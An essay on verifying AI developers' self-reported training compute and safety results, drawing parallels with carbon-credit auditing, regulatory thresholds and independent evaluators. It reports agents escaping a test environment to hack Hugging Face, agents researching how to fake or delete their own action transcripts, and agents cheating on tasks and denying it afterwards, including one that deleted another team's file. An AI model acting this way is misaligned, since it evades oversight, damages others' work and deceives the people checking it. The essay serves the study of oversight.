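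Satellite images still need some interpretation. ESA's *Earth from Space* describes a Biomass satellite image of Indonesian Papua from October 2026 that shows an oil palm plantation more than 20 kilometres wide and, beside it, a small dark rectangle that ESA says is "possibly" a more recent clearing. Confirming that would require other images or a site visit.

Satellite estimates of tonnes emitted depend heavily on ground data. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) estimates NOx emissions at two-week intervals from the power plant of Colossus 2, a large AI data centre, using a method first calibrated against stack monitors at seven other US power plants. This works in a country with many well-tested monitors, but outside checks are most needed in places without them, where it is hard to tell whether a method calibrated elsewhere still works. If the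 local monitors give false readings, calibrating against them would build the error into the satellite estimate.

The firms that sell monitoring may also have a stake in the result. A company that supplies stoves, meters and software in return for a share of the credits earns more when the monitoring produces more credits. Gujarat's remedies for auditors could apply to these firms too. A standards body could specify the satellite data, formula and software version before anyone has seen the result. Publishing the raw readings and code would let outsiders redo the calculation, though families might reasonably object to having their cooking times published.

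For forest projects, better satellite images would improve estimates of what would have happened without the project, because the same satellites measure the comparison forests. But someone still has to choose which forests to compare. In the 2023 REDD+ study, that choice reversed the results for some projects, and sharper images would not have shown which comparison was right.

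## Self-reported AI compute and safety results

AI developers also report figures that outsiders can rarely check. Two kinds, training compute and safety results, now matter to regulators. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A safety result is the outcome of a test, such as how often a model helps with chemical weapons or cheats on a task.

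Training compute is much like the coal a power plant burns, because an inspector with the records could recount the hours the chips ran and the calculations they did. A safety result is more like a forest baseline. It depends heavily on the method and stands in for something the tester can't observe, which is how the model will behave once millions of people use it. This second comparison is looser, because people may eventually discover what a model's tests missed after its release, whereas nobody will ever see the deforestation that a project prevented.

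In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation for lessons on auditing AI. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI developers accountable without carefully designed institutions around them. The more specific parallels with carbon markets below are inferences. Nobody appears to have tested AI audits with an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

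### Two estimates for one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The other method starts from the model:

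training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. These estimates fit standard language models, which use all their parameters for every token.

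Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, using 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. In its worked examples, the European Commission (2025) lists an H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second and assumes 50% utilisation.

| Method | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 0.96 × 10²⁶ |
| Hardware, 40% utilisation | 0.92 × 10²⁶ |
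| Hardware, 45% utilisation | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |
| Hardware, 50% utilisation | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |

California and New York set their legal threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can't observe utilisation, and a difference of 5 percentage points in it is enough to move this model across the threshold.

Honest mistakes can be larger. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit numbers. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers and measures utilisation against the 8-bit speed, but puts the 16-bit speed into the formula, will report about half the true figure.

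### Which operations count

The developer also has to decide which work counts as training. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers.

The compute used to generate synthetic data (text written by another AI model) counts if the data isn't public, including the compute for text that the developer discarded. Suppose the developer in the example used an earlier model of the same size to write 10 trillion tokens and kept the best 2 trillion as part of the 40 trillion. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing all 10 trillion took about 0.08 × 10²⁶ operations. Including all of them raises the estimate from 0.96 × 10²⁶ to 1.04 × 10²⁶, while including only the tokens that the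 developer kept raises it to 0.98 × 10²⁶. A model with a tenth as many parameters would cross the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in the same way.

The exception for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, could matter more. The Commission doesn't require the developer to count the compute used to train the large model, so the small one can stay below the threshold however much compute that was. A reasonable argument for the exception is that a small copy is usually less capable than the original. But the figure reported for a model can then leave out most of the compute used to produce it.

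The Commission accepts any method whose result the developer believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith may therefore have used 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is above the EU's threshold. That margin would be unworkable in a carbon market, where a 5% error in a coal test can be worth millions of yuan. It matters less for a threshold, because a model at ten times the threshold stays above it whichever estimate the developer picks. The risk is mostly with models near the threshold, and developers who know where it is can plan to finish just below it.

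### Thresholds and reporting duties

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The table compares the EU rules with California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) summarises the EU rules.

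| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Other test | Commission can consider technical criteria besides compute | Main duties need revenue over $500 million a year | Same as California |
| Estimation | Any method within 30%, with records | No set method; includes later fine-tuning | No set method |
| Main reports | Notice within two weeks; serious incidents | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model; critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours |
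| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. It also uses a much lower compute criterion to decide which models count as general-purpose, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this criterion indicative rather than absolute. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much closer to a pollution regulator's than to a carbon standard body's.

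A fixed compute threshold becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do as training becomes more efficient. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful attempts. If so, California's requirement to report on each new frontier model doesn't apply to most Claude models, even though some of them are among the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still have to give the state a safety framework if any of its models is above the threshold, and a reply to the post points out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule this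 out for the largest ones.

The investor David Sacks has made the opposite complaint about a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. He argues that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Both complaints can be right. If efficiency triples every year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both thresholds. Meanwhile, cheaper chips will let more small companies train models above 10²⁵ FLOP that are no longer remarkable.

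### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can estimate how much computing a company can do. Data centres are visible in satellite images, and a site's power supply limits the number of chips it can run. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site can run about 71,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation would perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if they trained a single model the whole time. The building would look the same if the chips were used to answer customers' questions instead.

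The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to around 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it. That would give OpenAI the equivalent of 2 to 3 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, 2.5 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in about 28 hours, so OpenAI could cross it with a small fraction of its chips over a longer period.

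Spending figures have the same weakness, since readers can infer very little about any one model from a company's total. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50, the training run in the example would cost about $160 million, and Anthropic's quarterly spending would pay for about 60 such runs.

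Estimates for a single model therefore depend on guesses about the developer's decisions. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, partly because competition had left OpenAI too little time to scale up further. The argument is sensible, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it against the company's logs.

Kaplan reports that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. One possible reason is that many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. An outsider who estimated compute from all 2 trillion parameters of a model that uses 400 billion per token would overestimate it by a factor of five. Anthropic contacted a writer in March 2025 to correct one such overestimate, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

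Anthropic is better placed than anyone to know the true figure, and the lower figure fits Kaplan's account of rapid progress in training methods. A sceptical carbon auditor would still note that a developer benefits from being below a legal threshold and that only the developer has the data. But Anthropic gains little from a low figure if it publishes safety reports on its models regardless.

### Proposals for counting compute

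*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed recent proposal for using companies' compute records to verify an AI slowdown. Each company would log every workload in a database, with the type of chip, the number of GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip), the user, the model and the purpose. Auditors would check the database, and the company would publish the share of its compute that goes to each purpose. In one example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without an agreement and 20% with one.

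Dean and Larsen say that their own baseline method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to exploit its loopholes. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. That would be as accurate as many coal tests, but they estimated the figure from a design rather than measuring it in a trial.

Auditors would be more likely to find a large disguised training run if they sampled GPU-hours rather than log entries. Suppose a log has 10,000 entries and one of them disguises a large training run as customer service. An auditor who checks 200 random entries has a 2% chance of picking it. If the run used 5% of the company's GPU-hours, an auditor who checks 200 random GPU-hours has an over 99.9% chance of picking at least one from the run, though the auditor would still have to recognise it as training. Neither method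 would reveal chips that the company left out of the log, so someone would also have to compare the log with chip purchases and electricity bills, as China's inspectors compared coal reports with other records.

Labels for the type of research are harder to verify than the number of compute hours. An experiment on how to monitor a model may also show how to make it more capable, and an auditor would have to decide which kind of research it was. Dean and Larsen propose rules for distinguishing the two. Under any such rule, part of the count would be a judgement that a company could influence, rather than a measurement like the weight of coal.

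Anthropic has begun to publish some of these figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If the evaluators can look at raw logs without requesting particular files, they would see far more than a carbon verifier normally does. Anthropic would still choose the evaluators.

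### Who chooses the safety tests

SB 53 leaves most decisions about safety testing to developers. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and summarise its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must say how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to use any. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

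Developers also decide what would count as a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies with safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk, such as helping people who have basic training make biological weapons. Committing in advance is better than deciding after the test, but the company still chooses the tasks, the model version, the number of attempts and often the evaluator.

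An accurate safety result can give very different impressions depending on how the developer reports it. In tests by the AI security startup Gray Swan, 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. They probably aren't independent, because a safeguard that blocks one version of a request may well block the next, so the true rate for 50 attempts could be much lower. A developer could truthfully publish either the single-attempt rate or the 50-attempt rate, and most readers would find 1.4% more reassuring.

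SB 53's coverage also depends on how it defines an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the incident. The next month, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

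### What outside tests have found

Most public data on AI safety comes from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to change that. The company writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, and publishes every result.

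One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
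| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a safety result for one is weak evidence about the others. A developer would badly mislead customers if it tested its best model and let them assume the result applied to the whole family.

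*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. These results are compatible with Gray Swan's low figures for some models, because the tasks were different and "cheated" could mean once in a hundred runs.

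Different tasks also make it hard to compare outside results with developers' own. If a company reports 2% on its test and an evaluator finds 8% on another, both figures can be correct. The synthetic controls used for forests estimated the same quantity as the project developers' baselines, so the gap between them was evidence of over-crediting. A gap between AI safety results would suggest misreporting only if the evaluator had run the developer's own test on the same version of the model.

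Gray Swan's coverage is also uneven. Its tracker has reports on 78 models but cheating rates for only 20, and it has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but eight for Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker is independent of the companies it ranks in that Gray Swan chooses the tests, but Gray Swan is a security startup and may hope to sell those companies services.

### What evaluators get to see

Tests of released models can't show what happens inside a company. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI, has had some of the best access so far.

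Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, though they first expected to stay two (METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and left its own response to the incident out of scope. After the team questioned in draft reports how OpenAI had put together the data and noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. That is a good sign about OpenAI's cooperation, but it also means that the first set was incomplete, and a less persistent evaluator might have relied on it.

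For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, but Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR had the right to tell readers about this.

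Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the strongest argument developers have against wider access. An AI company's training logs may reveal the methods its lead depends on, whereas a power plant's coal test contains little that a rival could use. Secrecy may also protect the public, because those methods could speed up the development of dangerous models if they spread.

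It is mainly an argument against publication, though. Regulators can read fuel invoices without publishing them, and the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to keep developers' trade secrets confidential. The public would then have to trust whoever had seen the evidence. METR's right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material helps a little, because readers know which conclusions they can't check.

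### Choosing and paying the evaluators

METR declines payment from companies for these assessments, which avoids the most obvious problem with carbon verifiers. It did accept free access to OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth during the investigation. It also needs companies to invite it, so a research group known for harsh conclusions could lose its access, and that access might matter to it as much as a fee does to an audit firm.

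The way researchers paid and assigned auditors in Gujarat seems to carry over well to AI. A government or an independent fund could pay evaluators and assign them to developers. A law would have to guarantee access, because a developer can otherwise refuse an evaluator it hasn't chosen.

Random assignment would help less because it needs a reasonably large pool of qualified firms, and few groups can evaluate the most capable models. The same experts also move between developers and the bodies that oversee them. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

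California passed laws in 2026 to certify independent AI auditors, and the auditor registry must be fully running by January 1, 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). Certification may enlarge the pool of auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified and still filed inaccurate reports. In November, California also announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

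Regulators would also struggle to tell whether any such reform worked. Gujarat's experiment compared hundreds of plants, but randomly splitting five or six AI companies into two groups would show almost nothing.

### Repeating the tests

Back-checks may be easier for AI than for factories. A second team could rerun a random sample of a developer's safety tests within days, without visiting a site. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model it tested, along with the instructions, settings and scoring software. Companies update their models often, and a test of the current version can't confirm a result from an earlier one.

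The results would vary by chance even if the original report was honest. A model that cheats in 4% of runs will cheat about eight times in 200, but an honest repeat could easily find four or 12 cases. Back-checkers would need enough runs, or enough tests, to tell dishonest reporting from chance. Repeating a test also can't reveal what the test misses, just as a second visit to a kitchen can't correct the estimate of how much wood regrows.

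Training compute could be back-checked too. An auditor could pick a random stretch of training, rerun it from the copy of the model saved at its start, and check whether the result closely matches the copy saved at its end. The auditor would need the training data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Numerical results also differ slightly between machines, so the check would need a tolerance set in advance.

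AI agents may try to tamper with the records used to evaluate them, a problem that coal does not pose. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of their own actions. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had solved the task. An evaluator who relies on transcripts therefore needs to know that the agent could not access them. Signed records would help only if the agent could not control the signing.

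### Defaults for missing data

Regulators could copy the rule that US power plants must fill gaps in their monitoring data with unfavourable values. For compute, the natural substitute is the most computation the chips could have performed. If the developer in the example had no record of utilisation, it would have to assume 100% and report 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above California's threshold. A developer with good logs could report the lower, measured figure.

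China's default value for coal encouraged forgery. To avoid this, the value substituted for missing records could start near the developer's average utilisation and rise as more records went missing, as the substitute values for US smokestacks do.

Defaults for missing data are much harder to set for safety results. A regulator can replace a missing smokestack reading with the highest plausible value, but a missing safety test has no equivalent. If everybody agrees that a test for biological weapons risk is necessary, the regulator could sensibly assume that an untested model can help make such a weapon until the developer shows otherwise. However, evaluators keep thinking of new dangers to test for, and if each of them counted as missing data, no model could be released. Somebody would have to maintain a list of required tests, and developers would argue about what belongs on it.

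### Fixing the method in advance

Carbon crediting was best protected against self-serving choices of method when the method was set before anyone knew which one would pay the most. The EU's guidelines instead let developers estimate compute with any method within the 30% margin. Requiring results from both formulas whenever an estimate falls near the threshold would be a simple improvement, because a large gap between them would prompt questions. For safety tests, a developer could register the model version, tasks, number of attempts and scoring rules with a regulator beforehand, then publish all the results.

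Choosing a single measure can create new problems once the measure has consequences. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's results for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed that developers use it to limit their progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of the reported perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. OpenAI measured perplexity on private text from its own code base, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

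Developers ordinarily have reason to be proud of a low perplexity, but a limit on how low perplexity may go would give them a reason to keep the figure high while making the model more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model built without the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly because it would never expect a Z. They still consider the proposal useful, and think a concrete measure is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's figures in reply, notes that the measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

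Rules about safety tests would also become outdated quickly. Verra can keep a forest baseline for six years, but a test that separates good models from bad ones this year may be too easy next year, or its questions may have leaked into training data. Keeping the questions private slows the leak but also prevents outsiders from judging their quality. The American Enterprise Institute argues that transparency duties are the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair objection to writing particular tests into law, but a regulator could still require developers to commit to a test, whatever it is, before they see its results.

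### Nothing to sell and nothing to cancel

Every extra carbon credit has a price, so even a small exaggeration earns money, and a regulator can set fines as a multiple of the gain. Safety results have no price per unit, so a developer gains little from reporting a 3% failure rate instead of 4%, unless the difference decides whether it can release a model, avoid a legal duty or win a contract. Similarly, underreporting compute brings a large gain only when it puts the total below a threshold. Auditors should therefore spend most of their effort on results close to the thresholds that determine these outcomes, and fines would have to reflect the value of the outcome to the developer.

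A company that buys carbon credits can benefit when emission reductions are overcounted, but a company that uses an AI agent on its own files loses money if the agent cheats, so it has a reason to read Gray Swan's results and run its own tests. This helps with faults that customers notice, but much less with biological weapons or an escaped agent, where most of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers, as the harm from a worthless credit does.

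The missing unit also limits the remedies for an error. Verra could cancel C-Quest's excess cookstove credits. A regulator that finds a false safety result can fine the developer or order a recall, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off. If the company has released the model for public download, the copies will stay in use.
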